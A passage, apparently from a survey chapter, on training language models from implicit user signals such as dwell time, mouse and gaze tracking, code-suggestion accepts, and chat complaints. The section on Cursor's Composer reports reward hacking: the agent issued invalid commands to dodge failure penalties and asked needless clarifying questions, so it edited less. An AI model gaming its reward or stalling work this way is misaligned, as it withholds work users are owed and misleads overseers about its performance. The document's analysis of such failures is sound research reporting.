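Dwell time is at least as ambiguous for generated text. Readers may spend a long time on an answer because they are interested, because it is long or hard to follow, or because they were interrupted. They may leave quickly because the first sentence settled their question or because they gave up. A language model rewarded for raw dwell time could also learn to pad its answers, whereas a search engine cannot lengthen the pages it finds.

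*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from 5,400 users of a search engine that places a generated summary above its results. One user searched for conference poster layouts, looked at the summary for 42.6 seconds and then searched for two-column posters and colour schemes. The user complained that the summary was "Too Verbose", though a rule that treats 30 seconds of viewing as a sign of satisfaction would have counted it as a success. The user left the box for "Not What I Wanted" empty, so the second search didn't mean that the summary was off topic.

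On the test data, a fixed dwell-time rule correlated with users' ratings at 0.29, and a language model given only the query and the summary reached 0.35. A model trained to interpret each action in light of the query and the text had the highest correlation, 0.46, so behaviour does add information when interpreted in context. That correlation still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings.

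Chatbots also tend to display their answers gradually, so users spend part of their time on screen waiting. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times, found that users judged answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when the same answers appeared gradually. Display speed therefore affects both dwell time and ratings, and can make the two correlate for reasons unrelated to the text. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that pauses between messages had a nonlinear relationship with satisfaction in information-seeking chats.

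Companies use dwell time anyway. *SkillChain* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose developers count a longer average stay as an improvement in A/B tests. They also log how often users scroll to the end. This helps to distinguish careful reading from fast scrolling, but it doesn't help to distinguish careful reading from confusion.

Some of the ambiguity is easy to remove. Length and reading speed can be taken out by dividing the observed time by the time this reader would normally need:

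relative reading time = seconds on screen / (words in the answer / reader's usual words per second)

Suppose Ana usually reads five words a second and Ben two and a half, and both receive the same two answers.

| Reader | Answer | Seconds on screen | Expected seconds | Relative reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Long (300 words) | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Ana | Short (100 words) | 40 | 20 | 2.0 |
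| Ben | Long (300 words) | 60 | 120 | 0.5 |
| Ben | Short (100 words) | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |

Ana and Ben have identical raw reading times, which suggest that both prefer the long answer. Relative to the time they would normally need, though, both spent longer on the short one. Ben either skimmed the long answer or stopped partway, and a scroll log could show which. If he stopped halfway, he read 150 words in 60 seconds, exactly his usual pace. But he may have stopped because he had what he needed or because he had lost patience, and Ana's 2.0 could still reflect interest, difficulty or time on the phone. Correcting for reading speed also requires a decent estimate of each person's speed, which a new user's log can't provide.

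### Recording people as they read

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tried to learn more from how people read by recording the whole process. Their dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 multi-turn question-and-answer records from 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker chose a topic, calibrated a webcam eye tracker and asked at least three questions. In 695 records, the worker saw answers from two language models side by side and stated which was better. In the other 641, the worker saw one answer at a time.

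The website logged the mouse position, the estimated gaze position, and which character of the answer each was on about ten times a second. The researchers removed periods when the worker seemed to be typing or filling in ratings. They also assumed that a gaze stayed on an answer for one second after landing there, because webcam estimates are jumpy.

They then reduced each recording to a list of numbers, called features. These include the time spent on each answer, the furthest character reached, and the average position in the text during each of 20 equal slices of the session. Other features compare the two sides. If the mouse spends 24 seconds over the left answer and 16 over the right, the difference is 8 seconds and the ratio is 1.5. The lengths of the question and answers are also features.

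A random forest uses the features to predict which answer the worker preferred. It consists of 100 decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data. Each tree applies up to five yes-or-no tests in sequence, such as whether the worker got past a certain character, to estimate the preference. Averaging the trees' estimates gives both the prediction and a measure of confidence in it. To test this method, the researchers split the comparisons into five parts and predicted each part with a forest trained on the other four.

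### What 64% accuracy means

The forest predicted the stated preference correctly 64.2% of the time. The baseline, a ModernBERT language model trained on the text alone, was correct in 55.5% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no training on the task, in 53.0%. The text predicted preference poorly because all the answers came from capable models and rarely contained mistakes that a newcomer to the topic would notice.

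A predictor that is 64% accurate, where guessing would get 50%, is wrong 36 times in every 100. If the errors are random, the wrong predictions cancel out as many right ones and leave a surplus of 28, compared with 10 for a predictor that is 55% accurate. When opinion is closely divided, matching the information in one stated preference takes roughly 13 predictions (1 / 0.28²) at 64% accuracy and 100 (1 / 0.10²) at 55%. The higher accuracy is a large gain for a company averaging over millions of readings, but a single prediction is still weak evidence of what one person thought of one answer.

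The 64% accuracy is probably slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the comparisons, including those they later tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 60.7%, only about two standard errors above the text baseline. A sample of 695 comparisons has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because 27 workers did 80% of the tasks and one person's comparisons are likely to resemble each other.

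The side-by-side layout also matters, because a chatbot normally shows one answer. The features explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' one-to-five ratings of single answers.

### From predictions to a trained model

Unlike an ordinary reward model, the forest can't score new text, because it needs a record of somebody reading it. Chang and colleagues therefore used it to label existing pairs. They took eight small language models, with roughly one to four billion parameters, and first trained them to imitate the collected answers. They then applied a variant of DPO that gives more weight to the pairs on which the forest was most confident. They added a term to the objective to keep up the probability of the chosen answer, because without it training often lowered the probability of both answers.

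Each model answered 300 questions before and after DPO, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers from 1 to 10. The gains below are averages over the eight models, with standard errors of about 0.05.

| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy on pairs | Gain in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (ModernBERT) | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Forest without mouse data | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Forest without gaze data | 62.7% | 0.35 |
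| Forest with both | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

The near-tripling that Chang and colleagues report compares the forest that used mouse data without gaze, which gained 0.35 points, with the text baseline, which gained 0.12. The forest with 64% accuracy gained 0.19, which is too close to the baseline to tell apart. The mouse forest's lead of 0.22 points over the baseline does look real, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.37. The tripling is much less certain, because the baseline's own gain could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.23. A gain of 0.35 is modest for answers that scored around 5. It didn't come from padding, since the answers were about 11% shorter than before DPO.

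The workers' own stated preferences did no better than text alone, which is odd because the forest's labels only approximated those preferences. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the forest's labels having a confidence level, which the workers' lacked. That may be right, but the stated preferences also went through plain DPO instead of the weighted variant, so the comparison changes two things at once.

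A small human evaluation supports the automatic scores. Paid annotators compared answers from one of the eight models on 30 questions and rated them higher after the model was trained on the forest's labels. But this evaluation used the forest with both signals, while the best result came from the mouse-only version. Two annotators' overall scores for the same answers also correlated at only 0.25.

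### Cameras, mice and scroll logs

Chang and colleagues explain the forest's success by saying that people spend longer on an answer they like and tend to finish it. Using better eye-tracking equipment, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded 24 people in a laboratory as they read pairs of chatbot answers. They found that the rejected answers got more reading time per word, which seems to point the other way. The two findings are compatible because the preferred answers were longer, so they could take more time in total but less per word. The effect was also small. At the reported size, people would spend more time per word on the rejected answer in roughly 58% of pairs. The "rejected" labels came from an existing dataset and did not always match the reader's own choice.

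Gaze data added little in the IFLLM study and was hard to collect. Workers had to consent to the camera, keep their heads inside a green box on the screen and reach 70% accuracy in calibration. Gaze raised the forest's accuracy by 1.5 points, but the models trained with it were worse. Mouse movement was most informative for long answers, where workers had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll. Much of its value may therefore come from scrolling, which any website can log without a camera, even on a phone.

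Scroll and mouse logs are less intrusive than a webcam, but they are easier to collect unnoticed because browsers need the user's permission to turn on a camera but not to report the pointer's position. Chang and colleagues warn that their work could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

It is also unclear how well these findings would apply to ordinary use. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate every answer before asking another question, which gave them a reason to read both answers that most users don't have. Some workers read steadily to the end, some kept turning back, and some barely read at all, yet the forest applies the same rules to everybody. The training that follows is also shared tuning, although the researchers hope that the same signals will eventually support personalised models.

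## Code suggestions trained on what programmers accept

Code editors can log a clearer signal than reading time. The editor shows a suggestion in grey, and the programmer accepts it by pressing Tab or rejects it by continuing to type. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Tab model directly on these accepts and rejects. The model predicts the programmer's next edit, at the cursor or elsewhere in the code, and runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it was handling over 400 million requests a day by September 2025.

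### Training on live users

Cursor releases new versions of Tab, its code suggestion model, throughout the day, while most companies train on a fixed dataset and release a new model every few months. Cursor deploys a version, logs which suggestions programmers accept, adjusts the model's weights accordingly and deploys the result. Rolling out a version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

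The adjustment uses a policy gradient, a method for raising a model's average reward by trial and error. In a situation s (the state of the code), the model takes an action a (making a particular suggestion, or none) with probability π(a | s). The programmer's response determines the reward R. The direction in which to move the weights is then:

gradient of average reward = average of [ R × gradient of log π(a | s) ]

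Each update makes actions with a positive reward more likely and actions with a negative reward less likely. Cursor doesn't need a reward model for this, because the programmer's keypress supplies the reward, R.

The programmer sees only one suggestion per request, so RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open reproduction of Cursor's method, could not use GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. RLinf's editor plugin records a rejection if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer has only stepped away from the desk. The team had too few users to test this, so it used a language model to score the suggestions instead.

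Fresh data matters because the formula averages over the current model's actions. After an update, the log records the previous model's actions. Suppose the previous version often suggested an outdated function, programmers rejected it, and the update fixed the problem. Training again on the same log would keep penalising a mistake the model no longer makes, and the log would have no examples of any new mistakes. Developers can reweight old records by π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s), but this has the same weaknesses as inverse-propensity weighting for clicks.

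### When to suggest nothing

Sometimes the code gives too little information to predict what the programmer will do next, and even a perfect model should then stay silent. Jackson and colleagues explain how to teach this with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average:

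0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At p = 40% the expected reward is 0.15, and at p = 10% it is −0.15. The expected reward is positive only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%, because one accept cancels three rejects. Developers can set any other threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for an accept and −t for a reject. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

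The right threshold depends on how much time a suggestion costs and saves. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived the minimum chance of acceptance at which showing one is worthwhile:

p* = (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit the suggestion)

If checking and waiting take 3 seconds and an accepted suggestion saves 12, the threshold is 25%. If it saves a minute, the threshold drops to 5%, so a long suggestion can be worth showing even when it will probably be wrong. These times are hard to measure, though. The researchers' best predictor of checking time explained only 13% of its variation.

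A drawback of giving silence a reward of 0 is that the model learns nothing from staying silent, because the log doesn't show whether the programmer would have welcomed a suggestion. If training makes the model almost always silent in some situation, the log will contain almost no evidence that the model should start making suggestions again.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with an accept rate 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. With a starting accept rate of 25%, for example, 100 suggestions would become 79, of which programmers would still accept about 25, while rejections would fall from 75 to about 54.

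Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rate, the number of users, the length of the comparison or a margin of error. They also do not say whether they assigned users at random, and they report no measure of code quality.

It is also unclear how much the live training contributed, because GitHub got a similar result without it. In an A/B test, a November 2025 update to GitHub's Copilot assistant lowered the rate at which edit suggestions were shown by 24.5% and raised the acceptance rate by 26.5%. The rewards used in training came from a language model that graded suggestions against written criteria.

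Microsoft, which owns GitHub, later used records of user behaviour to improve such a grader. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes 24 rounds in which an AI agent compared the grader's verdicts with programmers' past decisions to accept or reject suggestions, then revised the grader's instructions. An edit needed a score of 0.8 to earn the reward, while a decision to suggest nothing needed only 0.5.

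### Filtering out unwanted suggestions

The older approach leaves the code-writing model unchanged and hides suggestions that a second model predicts the programmer will reject. Copilot had such a filter by 2022. According to Jackson and colleagues, it used 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the estimated chance of acceptance was below 15%.

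Mozannar and colleagues trained two predictors to decide when to show programmers a Copilot suggestion. They used two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen about 168,000 suggestions. The first predictor looks at the code and decides whether a suggestion is worth generating. If that is unclear, the system generates one and the second predictor decides whether to show it. On past data, the system would have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. It would also have avoided generating 13% of the suggestions.

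Stricter filtering raises the accept rate but also hides suggestions that programmers want. Of every 1,000 suggestions in the test data, programmers had accepted 225. A filter that hid 529 would have removed 46 of those, leaving 179 accepted out of 471. The accept rate would rise from 22.5% to 38%, but a fifth of the accepted suggestions would be lost. (Mozannar and colleagues calculate 45.6%, but their formula subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions instead of 4.6% of all suggestions.) The gain in actual use was smaller, with acceptance rising by 6% when GitHub improved Copilot's filter in 2023, according to GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023).

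*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of code suggestion filters on live users by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Accept rates rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%, but with only 157 to 278 users per language, these falls were not statistically significant. Because the accept rate is the fraction of displayed suggestions that programmers accept, a system can raise it by showing fewer suggestions, even if it helps programmers less.

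### From Tab to Composer

On 26 March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a request. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they used feedback from real users.

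Each cycle took about five hours. Cursor collected billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converted users' responses into rewards and updated the weights. It then ran the new version through a set of coding tests and deployed it if nothing had become significantly worse. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Faster responses could explain some of the drop in complaints. An edit may also persist because nobody has checked it, and a dissatisfied user may leave without sending a message.

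Training also produced two kinds of reward hacking. In one, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer has to issue commands in a set format, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer avoided the negative reward for failing. With the simplified Tab values, an attempt with a 10% chance of success would be worth −0.15 on average, while a discarded example would be worth 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

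The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the code that Composer edited, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and write the code, and the rate of editing fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Cursor's rewards came from real users and still encouraged both hacks, although Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught with real users, because a reward that truly captures what they want can only improve the model. Users can only correct problems that they notice and that the reward measures. Live feedback has also not replaced simulation, since Cursor trained the later Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

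### Do programmers accept good code?

Programmers often accept a suggestion before checking it, so acceptance doesn't reliably show that the code was good. Acceptance also favours short suggestions. If each line of a five-line suggestion has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole suggestion has a 59% chance, so a system that maximises acceptance should offer one line at a time.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict acceptance and using it to score correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut off at every possible point. When the prompt already included some of the solution, the highest-scoring version ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, that version was a single token.

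GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance, but found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions (*The road to better completions*). It therefore began to count accepted and retained characters as well, meaning text that the programmer inserts and keeps. This measure favours longer suggestions. An early model trained with reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions padded with comments, so GitHub had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments.

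In live use, the number of suggestions accepted can stay steady while the amount of suggested text that users keep falls. When Microsoft's developers replaced two Copilot models with one, the number of accepted suggestions per user did not change significantly (up 2.9%, ±7.5 points), but the number of characters still in place 30 seconds later fell significantly, by 13.3%.

Acceptance also depends on how the editor presents the text. In another Microsoft test, users accepted 10% fewer suggestions when the editor waited for the whole suggestion instead of revealing it gradually. In a third, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals by 22% with the same model. Training on raw accepts and dismissals could therefore reward or penalise a model for the editor's behaviour.

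Checking whether code survives for 30 seconds, or even the five minutes that Microsoft also measured, won't reveal most bugs. De Moor and colleagues cite a study of early-2025 AI tools in which experienced developers believed they were 20% faster but took about 20% longer. They also cite research linking AI assistance to more duplicated code and more code that programmers soon rewrite. These findings cover AI assistance in general, so they don't show that training on acceptance caused the problems, but they are a good reason not to treat programmers' satisfaction as proof of good code. None of the live tests described here counted bugs or security flaws. Code with a security hole can work well enough to stay in a product for years, and it would count as a success if judged by acceptance, retention or the absence of complaints.

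### One model for every programmer

Tab and Composer are both examples of shared tuning, although their suggestions differ between programmers because the surrounding code differs.

Some evidence suggests that adapting to individual programmers would help. De Moor and colleagues examined suggestions that their filter had misjudged and found that acceptance was often a matter of personal preference. They call personalisation the "lowest-hanging fruit" for improving their design. Mozannar and colleagues, however, found only a small gain in the Microsoft data. Their predictor scored a randomly chosen accepted suggestion above a randomly chosen rejected one 78.0% of the time for programmers who were not in its training data, and 79.5% of the time when it was given the programmer's identity and had trained on some of their other sessions.

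A programmer's current activity may matter more. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers had labelled what they were doing at each suggestion, such as checking it or thinking about something else. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of acceptance predictions from 62% to 84%. An editor can't observe this activity directly, and a fixed profile of the programmer would miss it because it changes from minute to minute.

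The threshold for showing a suggestion may be the simplest thing to personalise. Under Mozannar and colleagues' formula, if an accepted suggestion saves 10 seconds, a programmer who can check it in 2 seconds should see it when its chance of acceptance is above 20%, while one who needs 5 seconds should see it only above 50%. Some GitHub users have complained that its edit suggestions appear too readily, while others have wanted more of them. In November 2025, GitHub was exploring a version that would show suggestions more or less readily depending on which ones each developer accepted, dismissed or ignored. Cursor was considering versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, but everyone in the same group would still get the same model.

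## Learning from what chat users write next

In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), a user tells a chatbot to answer with YES or NO and asks whether water is wet. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user writes back "I said YES or NO only." The user's message explains the mistake, whereas a programmer who dislikes a code suggestion usually just keeps typing. A classifier, typically a language model prompted with a list of categories, would label the message as negative feedback with a correction. A developer could then build a DPO training pair from the original question, with "YES, water is wet" as the rejected answer and "YES" as the preferred one.

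The chat log contains the rejected answer, but the preferred one may have to come from somewhere else. If the chatbot's next reply fixed the problem, that reply can be used. Otherwise, a stronger model or the model being trained can write a new answer. Researchers have tried all three, and they disagree about whether the content of the user's complaint helps.

### What follow-up messages contain

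Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted follow-up messages into five categories. One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. Of the 223 that remained after offensive and non-English conversations were removed, 77 contained feedback.

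| Category | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Thanks or praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Complaints outnumber thanks because a complaint may get the user a better answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the whole collection, and it flagged about 174,000 pieces of feedback, roughly 15 negative for every positive one. But in the conversations they had labelled by hand, only 43% of what the model flagged was correct.

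Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same categories but labelled every user message after the first, in 109 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat. People mostly use LMSYS to compare chatbots, while WildChat gave its users free access to GPT models for everyday tasks in exchange for their logs. More than half of the user messages in the later turns of long conversations contained feedback. This share is probably an overestimate for LMSYS, because the researchers reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya's team had already found feedback.

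Other counts are much lower. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes WildFeedback, a dataset of WildChat conversations, of which GPT-4 labelled 12% as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. Explicit feedback, such as a click on ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, is rarer still. Only 1% to 3% of users give it, according to an estimate the paper cites.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as feedback, since "Are you sure?" may be a complaint or plain curiosity. Two members of Liu's team agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini did much worse, even with the team's improved prompt. Given whole conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none, which makes its labels unreliable as training data.

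### Early experiments with BlenderBot

Earlier researchers used cruder signals. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) worked with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot for casual conversation. They recorded whether the user replied, how long the reply was and what mood it expressed, and trained a classifier to predict each of these from the chatbot's message. They then used the classifier's scores to choose the best of 20 candidate replies (best-of-N). In the table, the lead is the percentage of crowdworker comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

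| What the classifier predicted | Lead over ordinary BlenderBot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply didn't improve quality, and it made the chatbot more provocative. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been antagonising people into answering. Selecting for long replies produced the largest lead but also more unfriendliness. Only selecting for joyful replies came with both better ratings and better behaviour. Because a long reply can be an angry one, developers have to consider what the user wrote to judge whether an answer was good.

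### Poor answers and poor prompts

Users may complain about an answer because their own request was incomplete. For example, someone who requests a chart and then asks for a label on the y-axis has received what they first asked for. If most complaints are like this, a model trained on them will learn to avoid reasonable answers.

To test the objection that complaints follow poorly written prompts, Liu and colleagues scored prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. On LMSYS, prompts that drew complaints averaged 0.231, against 0.311 for random prompts, which supports the objection. On WildChat the two averages were nearly the same, at 0.317 and 0.314. Refusals don't explain the complaints in either collection, since they made up less than 3% of replies and were no more common before a complaint than elsewhere.

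Praise was a less reliable signal than complaints. The LMSYS prompts that led to praise had the lowest average quality of all, 0.181, and in both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Many came from people who were trying to get a chatbot to break its rules and thanked it when it did. A developer who trains a model to favour praised answers would train it to give in to such requests.

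However, a decent prompt can still leave out something the user cares about, and a comparison of first and second replies suggests that many did. The team used a reward model to compare the chatbot's replies before and after the complaint. When given the complaint, the model scored the second reply higher 74% of the time on WildChat and 58% on LMSYS. When given only the original prompt, it did so 29% and 25% of the time. If the complaints had mostly been about errors, the corrected reply should usually have scored higher in both cases. The test is a little biased against second replies, though, because a reply that opens with an apology or contains only the corrected part doesn't fit the original prompt well.

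Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked at this more directly in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They had a language model split each follow-up into points and decide whether every valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy each one. In WildFB, another collection of feedback from WildChat, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as requirements, such as a factual correction, and 43% as optional refinements, such as a request for an analogy. It judged that the other 38% gave no usable guidance, often because they were vague or belonged to a new request. A separate model agreed with 83% to 85% of these labels.

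The objection is partly right. Among the usable points, optional refinements outnumber requirements by more than two to one, so one person's complaint is often poor evidence of what the next person with a similar prompt will want. This doesn't make the prompts bad, since people often find out what they want only when they see an answer that lacks it.

### Training on the content of complaints

Don-Yehiya's team trained models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human annotator preferred these models to the originals in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the originals had not been trained to chat, so training on almost any sensible conversations would have helped.

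Liu and colleagues took 20,000 conversations in which GPT-4o-mini had detected a complaint and had the same model write a better answer to each prompt. In one version the model saw only the prompt, and in the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. As a control, it answered 20,000 prompts from randomly chosen conversations. They then trained two older open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they also used KTO, a method that trains a model to favour answers individually labelled good and avoid those labelled bad.

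GPT-4 graded the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by the benchmark's authors. WildBench has 1,024 harder requests from real users, of which the researchers used 500. Its prompts average about 500 tokens, against 92 for MT-Bench. These are the results for the WildChat data:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
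|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The last two rows use the same prompts and the same writer, so the difference between them is the effect of the complaint's content. Including that content raised both models' MT-Bench scores by about half a point, but lowered their WildBench scores, by 4.6 points for Vicuna and about 20 for Mistral. Random prompts with no feedback gave the best WildBench results. With the LMSYS data, the complaints' content also lowered both models' WildBench scores, and it raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score.

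Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Training aimed at known failures may help on easy tasks but not be enough for hard ones. Alternatively, WildBench requests may already be specific, so a model that has learned to guess what users left unsaid will follow those requests less closely. The second explanation fits the results better because it predicts a loss on WildBench, not just a smaller gain. It is also consistent with how the reward model scored the training answers. Given only the original WildChat prompt, the reward model scored the answer written with access to the complaint above the one written without it just 9% of the time.

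### Pairing complaints with the model's own answers

Wang and colleagues reported gains on WildBench with DRIFT, which uses a user's complaint mainly to identify a bad answer. The rejected answer is always a real reply that left a user dissatisfied. The model being trained writes the preferred answer, given the conversation, the complaint and an instruction to improve. After a round of DPO, the updated model writes new preferred answers to the same prompts, and the process repeats.

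The aim is to keep the two answers in a pair different, because when a model generates both, they grow more alike as it improves, and there is less to learn from comparing them. Real complaints are also much more common than real praise. Wang and colleagues had about 11,000 conversations with dissatisfied users from WildFeedback. They used another 491, in which the chatbot had recovered and satisfied the user, for a first round of training.

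After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14-billion-parameter version's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Much of that gain came from longer answers, which such judges tend to favour. After correcting for length, the gain was 3 points instead of 9.

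Much of this improvement may not have depended on users. The researchers repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers graded by GPT-4 that contains no user complaints. The larger model's WildBench score rose slightly more than it had with real complaints, to 59.3, and the smaller model's slightly less, to 50.3. Hiding the complaint from the model when it wrote the preferred answers also made little difference. The benefit may therefore come mostly from contrasting a newer model's answers with weaker ones. Using randomly chosen ChatGPT replies as the rejected answers would be a good test of this.

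Because DRIFT doesn't promote answers that users praised, it avoids rewarding the chatbot for breaking its rules. In safety tests, Wang and colleagues found no increase in toxic output or in successful attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

### Rereading the answer after the complaint

Kleine Buening and colleagues do without a classifier, a reward model and a preferred answer. Their method, a form of self-distillation, relies on the model's ability to understand a complaint when it reads one. The model goes through the logged answer twice, once with only the conversation up to that point and once with the user's follow-up added to the prompt. For each token in the answer, the training signal is:

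log [ π(token | conversation, follow-up, earlier tokens) / π(token | conversation, earlier tokens) ]

A token that becomes less likely once the model has seen the follow-up gets a negative signal, and training makes it less likely in future. In the opening example, suppose "YES" has a probability of 0.7 without the complaint and 0.9 with it, while the comma after it drops from 0.6 to 0.05. The signals are log(0.9 / 0.7) ≈ 0.25 and log(0.05 / 0.6) ≈ −2.5. Training would make "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, so the model would be less likely to continue the sentence. If the user had instead changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the two sets of probabilities would be nearly the same and the model would learn almost nothing.

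Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. The two Olmo models improved only slightly. Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on every benchmark in the main results. The researchers conclude that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret what users write.

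Li and colleagues argue against learning from the whole follow-up, because most of it doesn't apply to other users. Their system, SLIFT, trains one add-on to the model by self-distillation, using only the points that every valid answer had to satisfy. A second add-on learns from the optional refinements. It reads each finished answer and either leaves it alone or suggests a change. In tests on general prompts, it suggested a change for about one answer in eight.

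Ordinary self-distillation on the same data made the model worse. The table gives the changes in Qwen3-8B's scores, in percentage points. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Method and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, WildFeedback (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | +2.6 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
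| Self-distillation, unfiltered WildChat (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Self-distillation, WildFB (Li and colleagues) | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.9 |
| SLIFT, WildFB (Li and colleagues) | +3.2 | +3.9 | −0.2 |

Noisy data can't fully explain the third row, because the unfiltered conversations in the second row should be even noisier. Differences in set-up probably matter too. Qwen3-8B's starting score on AlpacaEval was 49.3% in one study and 44.5% in the other, and Li's team trained the competing method through a small add-on to keep the comparison even. Until someone repeats both experiments under the same conditions, it is unclear whether plain self-distillation helps.

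One of SLIFT's ablations supports Liu's explanation for the losses on WildBench. The researchers trained the second add-on without any examples of leaving an answer alone, so it learned only to add refinements. Some users would have liked these additions, but they made Qwen3-8B worse at following the prompt. Its IFEval score fell from 86.4% to 72.2%, well below the untrained model's 82.6%.

### Polite users and failed tasks

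A user's thanks can be as misleading a training signal as a complaint. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied very small models that could run on a phone and learn each night from the day's work. A model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user responded to each attempt. Each night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp repeated this with different judges, for periods of two weeks to a year.

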